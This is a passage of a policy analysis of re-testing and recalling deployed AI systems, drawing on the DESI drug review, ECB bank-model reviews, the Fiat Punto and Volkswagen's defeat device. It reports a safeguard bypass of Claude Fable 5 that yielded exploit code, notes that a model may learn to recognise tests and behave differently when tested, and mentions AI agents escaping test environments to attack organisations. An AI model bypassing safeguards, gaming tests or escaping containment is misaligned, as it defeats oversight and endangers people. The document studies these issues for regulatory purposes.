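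### Why few proven cases are weak evidence of honesty

None of these cases involves proven falsification of a re-test. Cruise falsified an accident report, and NHTSA did not accuse Tesla or Waymo of falsifying results in the documents that opened its queries. The number of proven cases would be weak evidence about companies' honesty unless re-tests were common and regulators checked them well.

Suppose providers carry out 40 re-tests a year and falsify one in ten. Over five years, 20 of the 200 results would be falsified. The table shows the probability that none of these falsifications would be proven.

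| Chance of proving each falsification | Chance of no proven case in five years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 36% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 50% | About one in a million |

If all the providers were honest, the chance of no proven case would be 100%, apart from mistaken accusations. With weak checks, as in the first row, five years without a proven case would be only about three times as likely under complete honesty as under one falsification in ten, so someone who began unsure which was true should still take falsification at that rate seriously. With strong checks, the same five years would practically rule it out.

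The lack of proven cases is even less informative when there are fewer re-tests. If providers carried out only 20 re-tests in five years and falsified two, there would be a 64% chance of no proven case, even if each falsification had a one-in-five chance of being proven. AI re-tests are likely to be rare for now, because the EU exempts many older systems and developers' frameworks seldom require new tests of unchanged models.

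Recall queries also seem to be uncommon. The Waymo query was number 6 for 2026, whereas Tesla's recall was number 838 in its series for 2023. NHTSA appears to re-examine only a small share of fixes, presumably those it has reason to doubt. The queries therefore cannot show how often fixes fail, and a fix that NHTSA has not queried may have worked or may have failed unnoticed.

Falsification would probably be harder to prove for the medicines system than it was for Cruise. The San Francisco crash injured someone, was recorded on video and led to an official investigation. If the medicines system gives a patient the wrong dose, doctors may blame the illness or a staff mistake. A falsely cleared model that can help with biological weapons may show no sign of the problem until someone misuses it. Developers also keep many test results private or send them only to a regulator, so outsiders often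 have nothing to compare with the published conclusion.

Voluntary disclosures, such as Anthropic's about its biological-weapons filters, are better evidence of honesty than a lack of scandals, but they cover only what a company has found and chosen to publish. A regulator could reliably estimate how often providers falsify re-tests by taking a random sample of completed re-tests, obtaining the original answers and having another assessor mark them again. If all 60 re-tests in a sample proved accurate, the regulator could be 95% confident that providers had falsified fewer than about 5% of re-tests, provided the second check was good enough to expose a false result.

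## What re-tests of approved products found in other industries

Few AI systems have been re-tested, so nobody has a reliable figure for how many would fail. Other industries have re-evaluated approved products, sometimes thousands of them. The American review of old drugs and the European Central Bank's review of bank risk models covered enough of their markets to show how widespread the problems were. The Fiat Punto and Volkswagen's diesel cars are single cases, but they show two different reasons why a product that passed can later fail.

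### American drugs approved before 1962

From 1938 to 1962, US drug makers had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In 1962 Congress began requiring evidence of effectiveness and, after a two-year grace period, applied the requirement to drugs the FDA had already approved. There were more than 3,400 of these drugs, according to *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the FDA's account of the review that followed.

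In July 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council, which advise the government but do not regulate drugs, to do the first assessment. Their panels judged existing evidence, including what the makers submitted, and ran no new trials. They delivered 2,824 reports between October 1967 and April 1969, according to *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (Bryant, 1972), a federal court ruling about the review.

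The FDA then evaluated each report and published a rating. The maker of a "probably effective" drug had 12 months to supply better evidence, and the maker of a "possibly effective" drug had six months. If the FDA found that a drug lacked substantial evidence, its maker had 30 days. The drugs stayed on sale in the meantime.

*A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reproduces the FDA's answers to a congressional committee. The FDA reported that by 1984 about 2,225 drugs (about 65%) had passed, 1,051 (about 31%) had failed and 167 cases were pending. The pass rate is generous because a drug needed only one effective use to pass. The drugs had more than 16,000 approved uses, an average of nearly five each, so a drug could lose most of its uses and still pass.

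The FDA estimated that each approved drug had five copies or close relatives on the market. If the original failed, the copies had to come off the market too, but if it passed, each copy still needed its own approved application. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, by contrast, lets a provider use one model's favorable assessment to reduce the testing of another.

Some makers tried to avoid the review by using the 1962 law's exemption for certain older drugs. USV Pharmaceutical sold citrus-peel extracts for ailments ranging from bleeding to ulcerative colitis. Two of its products had never had an FDA application, and it claimed to have withdrawn the applications for seven others. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that none of the nine was exempt. It held that Congress had meant to exempt only drugs that had never been subject to the new-drug rules, and that the exemption did not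 cover copies of regulated drugs. Companies had filed 43 applications for such extracts and related compounds, and the Court saw no reason to think that one product worked better than another. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, two identical hiring tools can face different rules because one reached the market a day earlier.

### Why removing the drugs took decades

The academy's panels finished in less than three years, but the FDA took much longer to act on their reports. By December 1970 it had published fewer than half of them. Its commissioner had expected to publish them all by July 1971, but in February 1972 the FDA still had 814 to evaluate. It had also decided to leave 260 reports on over-the-counter medicines unrated and deal with those products in a new programme, although the academy's work suggested that only a quarter of such medicines were effective.

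The volume of work caused only part of the delay. Bryant found that the FDA had left some drugs on sale after their makers missed the deadline for requesting a hearing, although the law required the agency to withdraw them. He ruled that Congress had already allowed for the makers' difficulties by giving them a two-year grace period, and that the FDA could not keep extending it. He also decided to set the agency a deadline.

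Many cases stayed open for much longer. In the mid-1980s, an estimated 1,800 prescription products under review were on sale without an approved application, according to Citeline's *FDA's LIST OF DRUGS MARKETED WITHOUT APPROVED NDAs*. In February 2016, the FDA's directory still listed just under 250 products with ingredients in open cases, and about 200 of them were unapproved. The agency's website lists five proceedings as still open.

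FDA policy lets a drug stay on the market while its case is open, and a request for a hearing keeps the case open. This can last a long time, as it did for a combination of estrogen and an androgen for menopausal symptoms that estrogen alone did not relieve.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1972 | The FDA finds this type of combination effective |
| 1981 | It applies the finding to two more combinations already on sale |
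| April 2003 | It proposes to reverse the finding, and two companies request hearings |
| January 2011 | It asks whether they still want hearings; one withdraws in June |
| June 2025 | It asks the other company, Syntho, again |
| August 2025 | Syntho withdraws its request |
| May 2026 | The FDA decides that nobody has shown the products to be effective |

Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice on Estrogen-Androgen Fixed-Combination Drug Products* (2026), by a former FDA official, describes a case that lasted more than 50 years, though for much of that time the FDA thought the treatment worked. Even so, the final decision came 23 years after the proposal to withdraw it. The FDA waited 14 years to send its second letter, and Syntho gave up about six weeks later, so the agency might have ended the case much earlier by sending the letter sooner.

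Even then the FDA twice postponed the decision's effective date, to 24 September and then to 4 November 2026, to consider issues that interested parties had raised. A list of related notices in PolicyRisk's *KISUNLA Gets FDA Nod for Patent Extension Timeline* (2025) records the change.

While the case was open, the FDA refused applications to sell generic versions, so the delay also protected the existing sellers from competition. If the medicines provider could keep its €40 million of yearly profit for 23 years by asking for a hearing, the request would be worth €920 million, and the provider would not need to falsify anything to get it.

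The remaining drugs eventually became a small part of the market. *Review of Less-Than-Effective Drugs in the Medicare Part D Program*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found $43.3 million of claims for these drugs in 2006 and 2007. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, should not have covered them, but they accounted for about 0.04% of the programme's drug costs.

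### European banks' risk models

A bank must hold capital, mostly its shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The required amount depends on its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. For example, €100 lent to a safe borrower might count as €20, and €100 lent to a risky one as €100. Large banks can use their own models to calculate these weights if their supervisor approves. A model that makes loans look safer lets the bank hold less capital, so banks have a reason to prefer optimistic models.

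Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors re-examined models that banks were already using. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB project report on TRIM* (2021) explains that the review was meant to check whether the models met existing rules and gave reliable, comparable results. No new limit triggered the review, but regulators had come to distrust such models after the 2008 financial crisis. The ECB also wanted national supervisors to apply the rules in the same way, which in practice could make the rules stricter for a bank whose supervisor had been lenient.

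The review involved 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, according to an announcement republished by Finadium. The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings that banks had to correct, or about 25 per investigation. About a third had a material effect on capital requirements, internal governance or risk management, the ECB explains in its FAQ, so most were less serious.

Almost every investigation of credit-risk models found that banks had trouble estimating loss given default, the share of a loan that they lose when the borrower stops paying. The capital requirement rises in proportion to this estimate. If a bank assumes that it will lose 40% when the true figure is 45%, it holds too little capital for that loan, and correcting the estimate raises the requirement by 12.5%.

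Overall, the review raised risk-weighted assets for the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. GlobalCapital's *ECB* (2021) reports that banks' main capital ratio was expected to fall by 0.71 percentage points. The fall is fairly small because the review did not cover all their assets. Suppose a bank has €14 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, half of them from models in the review. A 12% increase on that half adds €6 billion, and the capital ratio falls from 14% to 13.2%.

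When a model might understate risk, ECB supervisors usually let the bank keep using it but required the bank to multiply its estimates by a set factor or keep them above a minimum until it had corrected the problem. The ECB (2021) applied these limits both where capital requirements were potentially too low and where the right level was highly uncertain, so part of the €275 billion increase may be a margin for uncertainty rather than a measure of hidden risk.

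Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) describes the whole amount as underreporting. The ECB said more mildly that "the banks held more risks than they previously estimated", and neither description shows whether the banks knew their estimates were too low.

### Did banks understate risk on purpose?

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) investigated this in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using records of individual loans in Germany. In 2007, German banks began using their own models to set capital requirements. They moved their loans to the new system in stages, so a bank's capital requirements could depend on its own risk estimates for some loans but not others.

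Borrowers whose loans were under the new system defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. An earlier version of the paper put the difference at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, although the lower capital requirement should have made them cheaper to provide. This suggests that the banks knew the loans were riskier than their models estimated. Banks that had more to gain from understating the risk also understated it more.

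The size of the study matters because a single bank can usually blame bad luck. Suppose a bank predicts 15 defaults among 1,000 borrowers and 22 occur. Even if the prediction was sound, chance would produce 22 or more defaults about one time in 20. But if banks make honest mistakes, some should overstate risk and others understate it, so a gap in the same direction across many banks is harder to explain.

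The financial crisis is another possible explanation, since it made many earlier forecasts look optimistic. Comparing two groups of loans at the same banks reduces that problem because the crisis affected both. The interest rates are less conclusive, because a loan officer may have charged more after learning something about a borrower that the model left out, even if no one had tampered with the model.

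The German evidence makes deliberate understatement more plausible in the ECB's review too, but does not show how many of the 5,000 findings involved deliberate understatement. Many may have come from poor data or from differences in how national supervisors interpreted the rules.

### The Fiat Punto's lost stars

Euro NCAP, an organisation backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings. In 2005 it gave the Fiat Grande Punto five stars for protecting adults. Fiat was still selling the car, by then called the Punto, when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017. The Punto became the first car to receive no stars.

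The car had changed little in 12 years, but Euro NCAP had made its tests broader and harder. In 2005 it gave separate ratings for adults, children and pedestrians. In 2009 it introduced a single overall rating that also covered crash-prevention equipment, and it later added harder crash tests. A car needed a minimum score in every area to earn a star.

| Area | Grande Punto, 2005 | Punto, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
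| Adults in the car | Five stars | 51% |
| Children in the car | Three stars | 43% |
| Pedestrians | Three stars | 52% |
| Equipment that helps prevent crashes | No separate rating | 0% |
| Overall | No overall rating | Zero stars |

The Punto still gave some protection in a crash. Its scores for protecting people were around half of the maximum, and it got zero stars because it lacked safety equipment. It had fallen behind newer cars, which a buyer in 2016 who saw the old five stars could easily have missed. Nothing in the result suggests that the 2005 rating was false or that the car had become weaker.

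An overall AI safety grade could mislead in the same way. If the regulator gave the medicines system its lowest grade because the provider had not met a new record-keeping duty, hospitals might think its answers had become dangerous. Publishing the result for each requirement, with the date and version of the test, would avoid this confusion.

Euro NCAP could not order Fiat to stop selling the Punto, because its ratings have no legal force. Fiat ended production in 2018, but the car was already an old model, so the rating may have had little to do with that decision.

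### Volkswagen's certified diesel cars

In 2014, Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University published *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the study. The researchers used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed within the limit on most routes.

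Both Volkswagens met the same limit in a laboratory. Their software recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and used the full emissions controls only during the test. Regulators could have repeated the test every year, and the cars would have passed each time. The limit had not become stricter, and the researchers found the problem only because they measured the cars under different conditions.

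Many diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, partly because real driving puts different demands on an engine, so high emissions on the road did not by themselves prove that Volkswagen was cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and in December 2014 recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars the following year and found that they still exceeded the limit.

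State and federal regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the difference. In September 2015, about 16 months after the university's study appeared, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the tests. The first US notice of violation covered roughly 482,000 cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years, and the company later put the worldwide number at about 11 million. It pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

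Volkswagen had a reason to explain its old models because regulators refused to approve its new ones. AI regulators could apply the same pressure where they approve new systems. A provider that wants approval for its next medicines system might first have to explain why the current one gives more dangerous answers in hospitals than in the test.

### Telling a stricter standard from a false result

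The drugs and the Punto failed because the standard had risen. The FDA had approved the drugs only for safety, so its approval of a drug later found not to work could still have been correct. Volkswagen's results were false under the old standard. The bank models fall between these cases. Many were too optimistic under rules that already applied, but the ECB's figures don't show which errors were honest and which were deliberate.

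To tell the cases apart, the assessor needs to run the old test again and also compare performance in ordinary use with the old limit. The old test alone is not enough, because the Punto would presumably still earn five stars under the 2005 tests and the Volkswagens did pass the old laboratory test. The table shows how this works for the medicines system, which passed at release with a measured error rate of 0.3%.

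| Old test today | Error rate in hospitals | What it suggests | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% | The old result was sound, but the system fails the new 0.1% limit | Fiat Punto |
| 0.3% | 2% | The old test was unrealistic, or the system behaves differently when tested | Volkswagen |
| 2% | 2% | The system has become worse, or the original result was wrong | Some bank models |

The result in the second row does not show whether the provider intended to cheat. In the Volkswagen case, investigators could point to software that engineers had written to recognise the test. An AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone planning it, so a similar gap could come from a badly designed test, a property of the model or deliberate cheating. The assessor would need training records and internal messages to tell which it was.

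### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drugs and cars have stable designs. A tablet sold in 1972 could have the same formula as in 1962, so a ten-year review can still reach a useful conclusion. The academy's panels alone took nearly three years, and a developer might replace or retire an AI model in that time. The provider of a short-lived product also gains more from a short delay. If the medicines system has two years of use left, a one-year appeal covers half of its remaining life.

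The West Virginia researchers also didn't need Volkswagen's permission or help to test its cars, and a car kept in a garage would still have the same software a year later. Researchers can test a hosted AI system through an ordinary account, if its terms allow it, but they cannot keep a copy. If they publish a bad result, the provider can change the system overnight and truthfully say that the current version behaves differently. Changing the Volkswagens required a recall, which let the regulator compare cars before and after the update. An AI regulator would need a stored copy of each version to make the same comparison.

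Being able to change quickly also helps, because the medicines provider can give a genuine fix to all 200 hospitals at once, whereas a carmaker has to wait for owners to bring in their cars.

Re-testing an AI system is much cheaper than re-testing a drug. New trials of more than 3,400 drugs would have been slow and extremely expensive, which helps explain why the panels relied on existing evidence. Marking a 3,000-question test of the medicines system costs about €20,000, so a regulator could test 3,400 similar systems for €68 million. But the work would take 850,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 500 pharmacists, so the shortage of qualified people could still cause a queue. Tests for dangerous capabilities can cost far more because specialists must spend time on elicitation.

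Bank models are a closer comparison because they are software that companies build and run themselves. But supervisors can eventually check a bank's predictions against the number of borrowers who default. Harm from an AI system may go unnoticed, so the test often has to provide most of the evidence, and mistakes in the test are harder to discover.

The Volkswagen case showed that official test conditions can hide what a product does in ordinary use, which is a strong reason to test the medicines system through hospital accounts as well. The method that Behn and colleagues used also works for software. For example, a provider might tell the regulator that its error rate is 0.05% while setting aside enough money for compensation claims to cover a rate of 0.3%. The difference could be ordinary caution, but it would justify checking the original answers more closely.

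The drug review's main weakness was legal rather than technical, so it could easily recur with AI. When a product can stay on sale during an open case, its maker benefits from every extension. A regulator can reduce that benefit by setting a final decision date and making the provider renew any hearing request regularly, perhaps every three months. The FDA's treatment of copies is also useful for AI, since many products may run on one model. A serious fault in the model is a good reason to restrict every product that depends on it until the product's provider shows that the restriction is unnecessary. But a pass for the model should not clear all of those products, because their prompts, filters and users may differ.

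The drug and bank figures do not predict how many AI systems would fail a stricter safety test. The 31% of drugs that failed had been approved under rules that did not require proof that they worked, and the 12% increase at European banks measures assets rather than failed models. Volkswagen and the Punto are even less useful for this, since they are famous because their results were unusual.

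## What happens to a system that fails

If the medicines system fails its re-test, the 200 hospitals that use it will keep doing so until somebody acts on the result. The regulator can make the provider withdraw the system, restrict who may use it or for what, or add safeguards and test it again. It can also grant a waiver that lets the system stay in use above the threshold until a fixed date, or change the threshold so that the system no longer exceeds it.

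| Response | Cost to users | Remaining risk | Effect on honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Highest, because the service stops | None from the system, but patients may turn to something worse | Discourages it, because an honest failure costs the provider all its sales |
| Restrict access | Falls on the excluded users or uses | Depends on whether the restriction covers the dangerous cases | Discourages it less, because most sales continue |
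| Add safeguards and test again | More refusals and false alarms | Whatever the safeguards miss | Encourages it if the provider expects to pass next time |
| Grant a timed waiver | None at first | Unchanged until the deadline | Encourages it, but also rewards delay |
| Change the threshold | None | Unchanged, and now permitted | Removes the reason to hide this result, but encourages lobbying |

A restriction works best when the failures fall into a few kinds of question. If most dangerous answers concern children's doses, hospitals can send those questions to a pharmacist and keep the system for the rest. New safeguards need a re-test with fresh questions, because a filter built around the known failures would catch those even if it missed others. A waiver should end automatically, because the American drug review showed how long a product can stay on sale when removing it requires a further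 decision.

Relaxing the threshold is sometimes right. Suppose the regulator learns that pharmacists give dangerous answers 0.15% of the time. A limit of 0.1% could then push patients away from a system with a rate of 0.12% and towards pharmacists, who give dangerous answers more often. But a regulator that relaxes a limit just after a large provider fails will appear to favour that provider. The regulator should publish its evidence and apply the new limit to everyone.

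The severity of the remedy also affects whether a provider gains by falsifying. In the earlier example, falsifying had an expected cost of €20 million for the medicines provider. Reporting a failure honestly would cost it about €10 million if the system were taken off the market for 90 days, and €40 million if it were taken off for a year. With these figures, falsifying costs the provider less than honesty when a withdrawal lasts more than six months.

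A provider that expects an easy waiver has less reason to fix problems before the test. The regulator can reduce this risk by tying leniency to disclosure. It could give a provider time to repair the system if the provider promptly reports the failure, and end the provider's market access immediately if it hides the failure.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to reassess a model that customers were already using. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

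Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

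| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, 19 days after the suspension |

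In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. He also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. An order aimed at some users excluded all of them, which shows that a provider can apply a narrow restriction only if it can already tell its users apart.

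Anthropic first tested whether the bypass had given users anything new. It found the same vulnerabilities with weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. All eight other models it tried could produce the code that demonstrated an attack, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work and had not exposed the advanced skills that distinguish Mythos 5.

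Anthropic then worked with the government on a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

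Anthropic's announcement names the models the company compared and gives the 99% figure, but does not include the number of attempts or any of CAISI's data. The company would need about 300 independent attempts, all blocked, to be 95% confident that the block rate was above 99%, by the calculation used for the medicines test. Even then, the figure would apply only to the reported technique, and a different bypass might work more often. The result is therefore better evidence that Anthropic fixed one weakness than that the model was safe in general.

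The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it first came out. Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate from before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how many more harmless requests are blocked. If users sent ten million harmless coding requests a day, an increase in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would divert another 100,000 requests a day to the older model.

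### Anthropic's objection to the standard

Anthropic objects that developers and governments have no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A user who gets past the filter may therefore get answers only to requests in that margin, and Anthropic believes this is what happened in Amazon's test. A method that unlocked a whole class of harmful behaviour would be much more serious, but nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the time it returned.

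With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is drafting a scale that scores a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different attacks does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

The objection is fair, because a developer cannot prepare for a test that has no written pass mark. CAISI reportedly considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong already, so it is unclear what the new filter had to achieve before the government would lift the controls. A published standard would also help the government show that it had acted on evidence, which matters because its relations with Anthropic were already poor. The Department of Defense had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year. Bove reports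 that this followed Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

The government could not have known on 12 June what the later comparisons would show, so a short suspension while experts checked the report may have been reasonable even if the danger turned out to be small. The proposed scale also has a weakness, because the companies drafting it would be judged by it, and its first question compares a model with whatever else is available. If three developers released equally dangerous models in the same month, each could give its own bypass a low score by pointing to the other two. Comparing every model with the tools available on one fixed date would prevent this.

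The suspension may also affect what companies report in future. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant bypasses and to share new safeguards for independent testing. It has also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit bypasses. But a company that has just lost 19 days of sales over what it considers a minor finding has a reason to interpret "significant" narrowly. A scale agreed in advance would leave it less room to do so.

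Fable 5 was a new model, withdrawn three days after release because of a reported weakness. No one had tightened a threshold, and few customers could have come to depend on the model in that time. The case therefore shows how a compelled reassessment can work, but not what would happen to a grandfathered system. A regulator that suspended the medicines system after two years would face objections from 200 hospitals as well as the provider.

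### What the EU can order

In the EU, the authority in charge and the time allowed depend on the product.

| Product | Who acts | Time to comply | Maximum fine for misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | European Commission, through its AI Office | No fixed period | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| System built by the developer of its underlying model, or part of a very large online platform | AI Office, with some exceptions | A "reasonable period" | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
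| Most other AI systems | National authorities | At most 15 working days if the system presents a risk | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may first discuss the problem with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

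Under the article on penalties, the European Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, refuses access for an evaluation, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the cap is €600 million. If a model earned that company €2 billion a year in Europe, paying one fine would cost it less than withdrawing the model. But the article does not expressly prevent the Commission from fining the company again if it continues to refuse.

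The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. Under the July 2026 amendments, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can order a company to keep evidence and can recover its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules. It can also impose a daily penalty on a company that fails to obey, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with €1 billion in annual turnover, that is about €137,000 a day. The medicines system earns about €110,000 a day, so a penalty of that size would remove the profit from delay.

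These amendments also deal with dishonest answers. A company may decline to answer a "simple request" from the AI Office about one of these systems, but if it does answer, it can be fined for incorrect or misleading information. When the Office requires an answer by formal decision, the company can also be fined for leaving something out. A provider that ran five tests and reported only the best would be easier to punish under a formal decision that asked for every run. If the Office closes a case because a company made commitments, it can reopen the case on learning that the company misled it.

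Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority evaluates a system when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if other EU product law sets a shorter period. If the company does not act, the authority must prohibit or restrict the system. This procedure is probably of little use against a grandfathered hiring tool, since most of the Act's requirements do not apply to it.

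The law already requires the withdrawal of prohibited systems. The ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

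### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

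Most of these requests apparently had little to do with safety tests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the group of more than 30 had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A separate set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use. The Commission did not name the companies that received them, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

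The Commission then turned to incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). That is some evidence of openness, but the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on an incident in May, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

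In October, the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine against either company or an order to restrict a model.

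Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This matters less for a re-test, because a deployed model is already on the market. For models released before August 2025, the Act's duties apply from August 2027.

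Providers can replace models quickly, which is a harder problem for re-testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down one model and is using another. A fine could still punish the earlier conduct, but an order to withdraw the old model would achieve nothing, and the replacement would need its own test.

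Experience with the EU's Digital Services Act suggests that formal decisions may be slow. Since April 2023, the Commission has opened more than a dozen proceedings and made 20 preliminary findings of a violation, but has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). The Commission tells critics that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. It recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, made concessions. At that pace, a developer could retire an AI model before the Commission finished a case about it.

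Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data-software company, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could do more damage than a fine.

The AI Office has also opened an anonymous reporting channel for people who work with AI providers, including engineers and contractors. They can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing their identity. Someone who knows that a provider hid four failed test runs could report it there, and the AI Office could then demand the records. Companies that build products on another firm's model have a separate channel for complaints about that firm.

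### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because customers reached it through online services that could be switched off. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the files and run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot turn off those copies or force their users to install a filter. It may not know who has the copies, since people can share, retrain and rename them.

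The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A developer of an open-weights system can partly withdraw it by deleting the files from its own website and asking other sites to do the same. The developer can only ask people to delete the copies they already have, so a recall depends on their cooperation.

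How much it helps when users agree to replace a failed model depends on the danger. Suppose 50,000 organisations have downloaded the weights of a model that answers questions about medicines, and 90% replace it after a warning. If the remaining 5,000 use it about as much as the others did, the number of dangerous answers falls by roughly 90%. Regulators can also order hospitals to stop using the model. But if the model can help someone build a biological weapon, one remaining copy may be enough to cause the harm, and people who want to misuse it are the least likely to delete it.

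Better prompts may show that a model exceeds a limit it seemed to meet at release, as in the earlier example of model A. The provider of a hosted model can then restrict it right away. A developer cannot undo the release of open weights, although a re-test can still help warn people about the danger and inform decisions about the next release. A regulator should therefore leave a wider margin of safety before a developer publishes weights.

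### Withdrawal or a 90-day fix

The medicines system runs on the provider's servers, so its regulator can choose what happens to it after a failed re-test. Suppose the system answers 10,000 questions a day and a thorough re-test shows that 0.3% of its answers are dangerous, three times the new limit. The provider admits the failure and asks for 90 days to fix it. If nothing else changes, the system will answer 900,000 questions in that time and give 2,700 dangerous answers.

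If the regulator withdraws the system, pharmacists can answer half of the questions, or 25 a day at each hospital. Of their answers, 0.05% are dangerous, or 225 over the 90 days. The other 450,000 questions go unanswered, and some of the patients who asked them make equally dangerous mistakes on their own. The case for withdrawal depends heavily on how many patients make such mistakes.

The regulator can also restrict the system's use during the 90-day fix. Suppose the re-test shows that a tenth of the questions, mainly about children's doses and drug combinations, produce 85% of the dangerous answers. If hospitals send those questions to pharmacists, about five a day at each hospital, the system gives 405 dangerous answers and the pharmacists give 45.

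| Share of unanswered patients who make a dangerous mistake | Immediate withdrawal | 90-day fix, no restriction | 90-day fix with restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 315 | 2,700 | 450 |
| 0.2% | 1,125 | 2,700 | 450 |
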